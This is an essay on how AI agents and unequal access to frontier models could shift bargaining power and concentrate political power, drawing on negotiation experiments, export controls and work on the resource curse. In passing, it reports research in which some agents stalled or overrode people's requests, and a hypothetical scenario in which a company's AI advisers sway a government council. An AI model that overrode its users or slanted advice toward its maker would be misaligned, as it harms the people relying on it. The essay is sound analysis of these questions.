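The median item cost $12, so these price differences are large. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates come from comparing repeated sales of the same item:

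price = usual price of the item + 2.68 × (seller has Opus) − 2.45 × (buyer has Opus) + adjustment for the market

The average participant sold and bought about 2.7 items. At those rates, the better model was worth roughly $14 to each person, not counting any benefit from the extra deals.

The same equation implies that almost none of this gain would remain if everyone upgraded. When both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents (2.68 − 2.45). The extra deals may not have benefited the whole group either. The all-Opus market that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three, two of which included Haiku, averaged about 199. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Opus agents won some of their deals at the expense of people with Haiku. If so, each person has a good reason to pay for the better model, even though the group as a whole gains little from the extra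 spending.

Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but participants also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be due to chance. However, it would take more than 150 people to reliably detect a true preference of that size, so some participants may have noticed a little.

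A disadvantage like this is harder to see than a colleague's faster computer. Someone who pays $14 for a lamp knows whether she is happy with it, but she doesn't know that a better agent would have bought it for $11.50.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay less.

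The experiment has limits. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who liked the idea, the stakes were a few dollars, and they were trading with colleagues they would see again. All the agents came from one company, which charges more for its stronger models and so benefits from the finding. The price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding generous trading partners as well as at haggling.

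Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated part of the experiment with books. Employees in six offices spent about five minutes describing their taste in reading to Claude, and agents then traded books for them. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. But the agents fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented. Given two books, an agent picked the one its owner preferred 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. People who explain clearly what they want may therefore get a benefit that a better model can't supply.

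### Cars, houses and bigger losses

Bargaining over a car or a house can affect someone's power more than saving a few dollars on a lamp. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost.

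Zhu and colleagues compared deals in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker one. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, which would be $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with weaker agents received about 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case. These figures compare prices, so sellers' profits after the wholesale cost would fall by a larger percentage. The researchers worry about ordinary shoppers who run a small model on a phone and negotiate with merchants that use large models in the cloud.

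Weak agents also made obvious mistakes. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to prices above its buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases. Several weaker models revealed their budget to the seller and then paid more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets also tended to stop haggling as soon as they could afford the price.

These models are old now, but newer ones still differ. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 of them against six types of simulated opponent. Depending on the measure, results varied two to eight times as much between agents as between types of opponent. ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and got a poor share of the gains, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and did considerably better.

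### When the stronger model gets less

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that the side with the better model often does not win when the two models come from different companies, although other results so far suggest that it generally does. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was.

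More capable models did create more value, and they agreed to fewer money-losing contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. Part of this gap would be easy to close, because a few lines of ordinary software can reject any contract that loses money, or any price above a shopper's budget, whichever model negotiated it.

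How the buyer and seller split the gains depended heavily on which company made the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. A model that favours buyers does badly for a seller, and the best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Among models from the same company, though, the more capable one usually did better, as in Project Deal.

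Patience mattered more than either. In the standard economic model of bargaining, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two people take turns to propose how to divide a sum, and delay costs both of them something. If a dollar agreed in the next round is worth *δ* dollars today, the person who proposes first gets:

share = (1 − *δ* of the other person) / (1 − *δ* of the proposer × *δ* of the other person)

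If the proposer's *δ* is 0.9 and the other person's is 0.8, the proposer gets 0.2 / 0.28, or 71%. If they swap *δ* values, the proposer gets 0.1 / 0.28, or 36%. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience written into the agents' instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental settings could explain.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that instructions hardly mattered, but the instructions were different. Telling an agent to negotiate hard mostly changes its manner, while telling it that it loses nothing by waiting changes which offers it should refuse. Liang and Xu also describe an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues in which everyone had the same model, yet outcomes still varied a lot depending on who had written the instructions.

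Better AI can't make up for a weak bargaining position, either. A tenant who has to leave her flat by Friday can tell her AI agent to act patient, but she still needs a new home by then. A landlord with 300 flats can wait. He also negotiates often enough to test which model and instructions get the highest rents, whereas she rents a flat once every few years.

Current agents sometimes waste advantages that a human would use. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), one side knew something relevant that the other didn't. Economic theory predicts the informed side will do better, but it did worse with all five models tested. Perhaps models trained to be honest and helpful give away too much. That would protect customers for now, but a car dealer has a strong incentive to pay for an agent without this weakness.

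Bargaining can also leave both sides better off. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups of people traded with one another and could use an AI adviser, an AI coach, or an AI delegate that acted for them. Only access to the delegate made groups better off. People who didn't use it gained more on average than those in the same games who did, because the delegate proposed trades that were also good for the other side. People chose whether to use it, so the non-users may simply have been better traders. Still, the result is evidence that people with agents won't always exploit people without them. Exploitation is more likely in sales like the ones Zhu and colleagues set up, where the two sides could negotiate only the price.

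### Who could use the best models in 2026

Anyone with an internet connection can use some AI for nothing, but the best models are much harder to get. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described a hierarchy of access to AI:

| Level | Access in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Free users | Basic chatbots, used mostly to look things up |
| Paying users | Over 50 million ChatGPT subscribers, out of more than 900 million weekly users |
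| Power users | Agents that write software or do research for long periods, used by a small fraction of subscribers |
| Preview users | New models before general release, such as OpenAI's Sol, which began with trusted partners |
| Insiders | Restricted models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, open to a small number of trusted organisations |

The first three levels differ at least partly in price. The last two require approval from the developer or the government, which no ordinary person can buy.

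In June, the US government showed how quickly it could change who had access to AI. On 12 June it issued an export control directive, citing national security, that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for all its customers, including Americans. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

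Customers around the world lost access to a product for nearly three weeks because of a decision they had no part in. A large company that already paid for several developers' models could switch to another, but a two-person firm that had built its business around Fable would have found that harder. Sharp and colleagues similarly argue that people with few alternatives rely on an agent more heavily and suffer more when it stops working. The order as reported didn't forbid access by Americans who worked at Anthropic, so the company could presumably have kept using the models while its customers couldn't.

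### Security and advantage

Security is a good reason to restrict some models. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's software helps the hospital repair them, but it also helps a criminal who wants to shut the hospital down and demand a ransom. The criminal needs only one unrepaired weakness, while the hospital has to wait for its supplier to write and test a repair and then install it on every machine. Giving the model to hospitals, banks and software companies a few months early lets them start repairs first. If everyone got it on the same day, attackers would often strike before the repairs were installed, and restricting the model later couldn't undo the damage.

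But a model that can repair software can also do other work. A bank that gets a restricted model to protect its systems could use it to write trading programs or negotiate with suppliers, while its smaller competitors would have only weaker models. Developers naturally trust large, established organisations first, and these tend to have the most power already. A government that decides who counts as trusted can favour its friends.

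A developer can reduce this side effect without giving up the protection. It can limit early users by contract to defensive work, set a date for wider release and publish the list of organisations with access. Or it can release the model to everyone with filters that block requests for help with hacking. The filters will sometimes stop a student or a small security firm with a legitimate request, but a shopkeeper who wants a better contract would still get the full benefit. Long restrictions are harder to justify than short ones, because the defenders gain most in the first months, while everyone else's disadvantage lasts as long as the restriction does. Any restriction loses most of its benefit once people can download an equally capable model.

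### Agents for people who cannot afford help

AI agents might also take power away from large organisations. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give everyone the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mostly to rich people. An agent could compare prices, cancel unwanted subscriptions, contest an unfair charge or find other customers with the same complaint.

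Small claims show why this could matter. An appeal is worth making when:

chance of winning × amount at stake > cost of appealing

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay a $200 medical bill and the patient has a 40% chance of winning an appeal. The appeal is worth $80 to her on average. If it takes her five hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her $100 and she gives up. If an AI agent prepares it for $2 and she spends half an hour checking it, it costs her $12, so the insurer can no longer count on her to give up.

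American health insurers have benefited a great deal from people not appealing denied claims. The research group KFF found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed their decision in 44% of the appeals. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, so the success rate would fall if everyone did. Even so, many valid claims must be going unpaid.

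There is little direct evidence that AI fixes this. The best-known early attempt was DoNotPay, a simple chatbot that helped drivers contest parking tickets. Its founder said in 2016 that it had overturned 160,000 tickets in London and New York. The company later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission found that it had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer, and in 2025 finalised an order requiring it to pay $193,000. Today's models are far more capable than that chatbot, but Pattison and colleagues give an argument but no measurements, and nobody has yet published a large trial that gives poor people AI agents and counts the benefits, refunds and appeals they win.

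Organisations will respond too. An insurer that receives thirty times as many appeals could start paying valid claims the first time, or it could have its own AI write thirty times as many refusals. Which is cheaper depends on who decides the appeals, because stubborn refusals cost the insurer money if an independent tribunal decides but very little if the insurer judges its own decisions. Even a tribunal doesn't always change how an organisation behaves. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, continued despite repeated defeats on appeal.

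Machine-written appeals could also hurt people if there are too many of them. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-funded groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. An office that receives more messages than it can handle might charge a fee or require people to appear in person, which would shut out the people the agents were supposed to help.

Companies can also refuse to deal with customers' agents. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon, WhatsApp and The New York Times have terms that restrict automated access, and that many websites use free software to block it. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its agent. Pattison and colleagues think the early rulings point to an emerging rule that an agent needs permission from the website as well as from its user. If that rule holds, a shop could block any agent that compares its prices with a competitor's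 and instead offer customers its own assistant, designed to work for the shop.

Websites have legitimate complaints about automated visitors, which can overload their servers, copy their work and commit fraud. A website also can't easily distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's. Pattison and colleagues therefore propose that people should normally be able to use an agent wherever they could act themselves, that agents should identify themselves, and that websites should restrict agents only as much as is needed to prevent a specific harm. This seems a fair compromise, though a dishonest agent would not identify itself.

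Giving everyone an agent doesn't guarantee that a group will do well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated people who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had an agent than when a single agent served everyone. Some agents stalled, and others overrode people's requests. When agents shared a budget, it helped to appoint a leader and state priorities clearly. A tenants' union might therefore do better with one agent that bargains for all its members than with 200 that each bargain for one, though the members would have to agree on who instructs it.

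Sharp and colleagues discuss a more ambitious remedy, "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to a reasonably good AI agent. The idea borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a just society should ensure a fair distribution of the things people need whatever their aims in life, such as rights and income.

Giving everyone a decent basic AI agent would help people claim what they are already owed much more than it would help them compete for something scarce. The law fixes how much housing benefit a family should get, so an agent that fills in the form correctly gets them the full amount, even if a neighbour has a more expensive agent. But when the same family bids for a house against a buyer with a better agent, a decent agent may not be enough.

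Someone would also have to provide the agent. A government could run one, but the agent would often have to prepare appeals against the government that controls it, and it would learn a great deal about every citizen who used it. If the government instead paid for people to use a private service of their choice, it would avoid some of these problems but send public money to the few companies that make the best models, unless people could also spend the money on open-weight models.

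## Whether an early advantage turns into lasting power

A company whose agents bargain better than everyone else's will make more money, but companies often lose their leads, and money is only one kind of power. An early advantage in AI becomes lasting power over other people only if its owner can convert it into other kinds of power and keep the advantage while rivals try to catch up.

### How one kind of power becomes another

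The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Ideological power comes from organisations that supply meaning and norms, such as churches. Economic power comes from producing and distributing what people need, military power from organised violence, and political power from making rules for a territory and settling its disputes. Mann thought none of the four was more basic than the others, and each can turn into any other, as Domhoff explains in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*.

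In Domhoff's account of medieval Europe, armoured nobles on horseback could once control their peasants without much help from a king. After foot soldiers with spears beat them in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315, the nobles needed kings to raise standing armies for them. Merchants wanted protection from bandits and access to new markets, so they lent the kings money for bigger armies. The merchants' economic power thus increased the kings' military power, which in turn made trade safer.

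An AI company could make similar exchanges by spending its profits on lobbying, selling software to the army, and shaping what people believe through a chatbot that hundreds of millions consult. Rose Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours includes an invented scenario in which a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a government council and also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, economic models produced for the council predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped without Apex having to use force.

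An early advantage can also fail to turn into lasting power. According to Domhoff, the state kept merchants firmly under its control for most of Chinese history. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the richest AI companies in the world, had to switch off two models for nearly three weeks because the US government ordered it to restrict them. Still, in a spring 2026 survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, nearly 70% thought the leading AI laboratories would gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*).

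### A simple model of catching up

A small model helps to show when a lead lasts. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure "capability" as a single number. Suppose the leader's capability *L* grows at a rate *g*, and a follower with capability *F* copies the leader, closing the gap at a rate *c*:

growth of the leader per year = *g* × *L*

growth of the follower per year = *c* × (*L* − *F*)

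A follower who is far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster than the leader. As the follower gets closer, there is less to copy and growth slows. The follower's relative position stops changing when both grow at the same percentage rate, which happens when:

*F* / *L* = *c* / (*c* + *g*)

The follower then has the capability that the leader had ln(1 + *g*/*c*) / *g* years earlier.

| Leader's growth rate *g* | Copying rate *c* | Follower's level relative to the leader | Time behind |
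|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | two-thirds | 5 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | one-third | 13 months |
| 4 | 2 | one-third | 3 months |

These are continuous rates. With *g* at 1, the leader's capability multiplies by about 2.7 each year. If the leader's capability stayed fixed for a year, the follower would close about 86% of the gap with *c* at 2 and about 39% with *c* at 0.5.

The size of the original lead doesn't affect the leader's eventual relative position, which is the same whether the leader starts two times or a hundred times ahead. A lead widens without limit in relative terms only if it keeps speeding up the leader's growth or slowing the followers' copying. Restrictions on chips or on access to models could slow copying, as in the middle row. If AI speeds up innovation and copying equally, the followers' relative position stays the same.

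The last row shows how measuring leads in months can mislead. That follower is only three months behind but has a third of the leader's capability, because the leader is growing so fast. A temporary lead could also be enough to do something irreversible, such as stage a coup.

### Whether AI speeds up the leader

AI developers could speed up their own progress by using AI to build better AI. If each improvement made the next one come sooner, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion, the first developer to automate its research might pull far ahead.

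Developers already use AI heavily in their own work, but the hours their agents run and the amount of text those agents generate don't show how much faster the models improve. Suppose researchers spend half of each project writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the experiments would still need chips and time.

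An explosion also requires that AI get better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, estimated that once AI could do all AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates rest on guesses about quantities that nobody has measured well. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

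Explosive progress wouldn't necessarily leave one company in front. In the Apex scenario, competitors start making explosive progress of their own within months. Whether Apex keeps its lead depends on how far ahead it was and how quickly the others can copy it.

### Whether followers can keep copying

Open-weight models are the best test of copying, because anyone can download them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In late 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. In the model, if *g* is 1, a one-year lag leaves followers with 37% of the leader's capability and a three-month lag with 78%.

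The two estimates use different measures, which may explain part of that change. Both also compare only models that developers have released, while some of the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, went only to a small number of trusted organisations. The public could therefore be much further behind a developer's own staff than behind its paying customers.

The US government has tried to slow copying by restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. The restrictions probably made DeepSeek's work harder, but they didn't leave it years behind.

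A free copy of a model is worth less to someone who can't afford to run it. Running a million copies takes an enormous number of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) together own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Training a frontier model is also expensive. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, the most expensive model when it came out in 2025. Concentrated computing power can therefore preserve a lead even after everyone knows how to build the model. But chip makers and cloud companies usually earn more by serving many AI developers than by backing one, which gives them a reason to help those that are behind.

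Stanford University's AI Index (2025) found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell about 280-fold in under two years. Falling prices make last year's capability available to almost everyone, but a buyer with a thousand times the budget can still run a thousand times as many agents.

How much that matters depends on the task. In the earlier lawsuit example, a customer with five agents had about a 10% chance of finding a decisive email, and a builder with 100 had about an 87% chance. If prices fall to a tenth, the customer can run 50 agents and has about a 64% chance, while the builder can run 1,000 and has a nearly 100% chance. After another tenfold fall, both will almost certainly find it. Cheap AI removes the advantage in a task that somebody can finish, like searching a fixed pile of emails. It reduces the advantage much less in a contest without a natural end,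 such as an advertising war, where each side can always use more agents.

The evidence on copying therefore gives fairly good reason to expect that a lead in models won't last, but less reason to expect the same of a lead in computing power. Even if no single developer pulls ahead, AI could shift power from people who work for a living to people who own AI.

### When rulers no longer need workers

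*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. States need taxes from workers, soldiers, and enough voluntary cooperation to run everything else. This need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment in education by autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

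If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that without redistribution, most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and everyone else would find it much harder to regain influence through work. Governments would get most of their money from taxing AI companies or their owners. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the result "the intelligence curse", by analogy with the troubles of countries that depend on oil.

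Suppose workers in a country earn 60 of its 100 units of income, and the government taxes all income at 30%. A school programme that costs 1 unit a year and raises wages by 10% brings in 1.8 units of tax, so it pays for itself. Then AI triples national income to 300, while wages fall to 15. The government's revenue rises from 30 to 90, so it can easily afford the programme, but the programme now brings in only 0.45 units, less than it costs. A government that cares only about revenue will end the programme, though one that cares about its citizens will keep it.

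Workers would also lose the ability to disrupt anything by stopping work. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that everyone has valuable labour that nobody can seize, although people can be locked up. She also said that if AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power. Her argument, like Drago and Laine's, is about AI that can replace most human work.

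Nobody knows when that might happen. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116 and about a 20% chance before 2050. The second question may include time to adopt the machines, but hardly 69 years, so the forecasts deserve little weight.

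Pensioners are a serious problem for the argument. Most of them don't work, fight or strike, and they cost governments a lot of money, yet democracies treat them generously because they vote. If votes alone can protect retired people, they might protect everyone else after automation. A supporter could reply that pensioners have powerful allies, since workers expect to retire one day and have retired parents. In a fully automated economy, nobody with that kind of leverage would have a personal interest in keeping the payments going.

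Kulveit and colleagues go further than Hadshar. They think owners and officials might lose power too, by handing more decisions to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise. In that case, power would not be concentrating among people at all.

### What happened in oil states

Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them as a warning and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil income per person, it fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

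Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made that comparison, argue that how rulers use oil money depends on the threats they face. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over. Oil money therefore doesn't always lead to mass poverty, but the citizens who benefited were ones their ruler had some reason to fear.

The evidence on democracy is stronger. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy.

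In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagree. They followed each country over a long period instead of comparing countries with each other, because countries with a lot of oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and some results suggested a benefit.

Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, so averaging over two centuries hides it. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. The governments of those countries then took over their oil industries and collected the profits themselves. If this explanation is right, who collects the profits matters more than whether the country has oil. The same may be true of AI, and most countries don't have a leading AI company to tax.

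Ross finds that oil most reliably helps autocracies survive, and there is less evidence that it destroys democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, discusses other exceptions to the curse, including Indonesia, Mexico, and Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, offers a model that helps explain the pattern. A ruler whom nobody could restrain before the windfall has little reason to accept restraints afterwards, because he no longer needs anything in return. Countries should therefore establish limits on official power before the money arrives.

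The comparison with oil could exaggerate the danger from AI. Oil in the ground keeps its value, but an AI model loses most of its value once a rival sells something better for less, so a government can't keep living off last year's model. The comparison could also understate the danger, because even the richest oil state needs people to serve as soldiers, while AI might eventually replace soldiers as well as taxpayers.

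### How monitoring could protect a lead

If rulers share wealth because they fear revolt, as Eibl and Hertog argue, better monitoring could remove that fear and so their reason to share. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Current systems can't do that reliably, although face recognition seems to have reduced unrest somewhat in Chinese cities.

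Coups are also a greater threat to most dictators than popular uprisings. In Svolik's count, coups made up two-thirds of unconstitutional losses of power and uprisings a tenth. If a ruler had a 6% chance each year of losing power unconstitutionally, split in those proportions, AI that prevented every uprising would lower the risk to 5.4%, while AI that prevented every coup would lower it to 2%.

| Threat removed | Chance of losing power each year | Chance of lasting 50 years |
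|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% |
| Popular uprisings | 5.4% | 6% |
| Coups | 2% | 36% |

On these numbers, a ruler reduces the risk of losing power far more by watching the generals than by watching the public, which makes little difference. The calculation treats the threats as independent, but officers often turn against a ruler during mass protests. A ruler also grows old, and when he dies his supporters normally have to agree on a successor. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI systems could remove that need by preserving a dictator's values after his death.

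People could once escape a bad ruler by leaving. Domhoff describes how early human groups used gossip, shunning and sometimes assassination to control anyone who tried to dominate them, or moved away. In Mann's account, the first lasting states arose in river valleys, where farming "caged" people by tying them to irrigated land. Monitoring could cage people in a similar way. A government that tracks bank accounts and border crossings can stop a dissident from taking her savings abroad, and one that reads messages can find out who is planning to leave with her.

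Monitoring can also slow copying. A company that watches its researchers closely enough to stop them from taking secrets to a competitor lowers *c* for everyone else. The company also has a legitimate reason to do this, because thieves and foreign spies want those secrets too. Hadshar acknowledges in her profile that tighter security slows the spread of AI, but she thinks it reduces the danger overall because insiders would find it harder to tamper with a model.

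Even so, a lead and a police force don't make power permanent by themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Skeptics think several of these corrections would work.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. After a capability is invented, companies have to build products around it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. By 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines.

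If AI spreads at that pace, legislatures, courts and competitors will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, partly because that would itself concentrate power and create single points of failure. They still list concentrated power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology.

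Slow adoption across an economy gives less protection against one determined organisation. A hospital has to persuade its doctors, insurers and regulators before it changes a treatment, but a police chief can order his force to start using new software immediately. Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people within a few years even though its method was unlawful. If a few organisations adopt AI quickly and the rest take twenty years, that delay creates a capability gap between them.

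But the leader faces many of the same delays. A government can buy a million AI agents and still need years to connect them to its tax records, and its officials may resist. Chatbots have spread much faster than electric motors did, but Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that asking a chatbot for a recipe requires much less change than reorganising a factory around it.

### Rivals, voters and taxes

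Competition is another reason to doubt that one company or country will keep its lead, but experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey disagreed about how much of it to expect. Asked about 2035, 46% leaned towards a world in which only two or three actors could build frontier models, and 54% towards one in which dozens could. Few chose the middle. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Most respondents lived in North America, and the question was about building AI, so the answers are weak evidence about who will hold political power.

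A country would have to grow very fast or for a very long time to overtake all its rivals combined, which 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world". No country now earns more than about a quarter of the world's income. If one with a quarter grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it would need about 11 years to reach half of the world's income and about 57 to reach 99%. Throughout, it would also have to give up much of its trade and stop its technology from leaking. Hadshar thinks a country could do this only with a concerted effort.

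But competition between countries doesn't necessarily protect the people inside them. Ten governments could be evenly matched while each dominates its own citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivalry may make this worse, because a state that insists on human soldiers and officials could lose to one that automates. Hadshar also accepts that concentration has some benefits, since a single developer would face less pressure to cut corners on safety and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities.

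Voters could insist on a share of the gains. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI, and that who will profit from automation is a hard economic question. If many companies sell similar models, competition may push prices down and give much of the benefit to customers. If chips or electricity remain scarce, more of the benefit will go to their owners.

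*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text a language model processes, and passing the law before governments lose interest in their citizens' welfare. The timing makes sense for the same reason as in Wiens's model. But a tax and a monthly payment would protect people's incomes better than their power. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Someone who lives entirely on a payment that officials can reduce is exposed to domination in Pettit's sense, even if the payment is generous. Owning shares in AI companies, or having a constitutional right to the money, would give officials less control.

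In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises predictions of gradual disempowerment for leaving out resistance. He says that in the scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes things worse and people slide towards disaster without fighting back. Real societies argue, organise and strike, often before a new technology has had its full effect.

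This is a good criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself expects serious conflict. Hadshar thinks almost everyone, including most powerful people, has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, but worries that they might not understand what is happening in time. AI advisers could favour the companies that built them, and events could move too fast for elections held every few years. She says researchers have hardly studied this problem. She considers the overall risk high enough to be very concerning, but her profile gives no probability.

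### Technologies that spread without spreading power

Most important technologies eventually reached almost everyone. The printing press started in a few workshops and helped to shift power from the Church towards city merchants. A lot of history supports the expectation that AI will follow the same course.

However, a technology can spread widely and still concentrate power if using it on a large scale is expensive. Cannon spread across Europe, but in Domhoff's account, large guns could destroy a noble's castle, and only states with big armies survived the arms race that followed. Knowing how to make cannon didn't help a noble who couldn't afford many. Open-weight models could have a similar effect if everyone has the model but only a few can run it on a million chips.

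The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found something similar when they studied the spread of 25 technologies around the world over two centuries. The delay between new inventions reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones shrank, but the gap in how intensively those countries used them grew. For example, a country with a few thousand telephones has adopted the telephone, even if most of its people still can't make a call.
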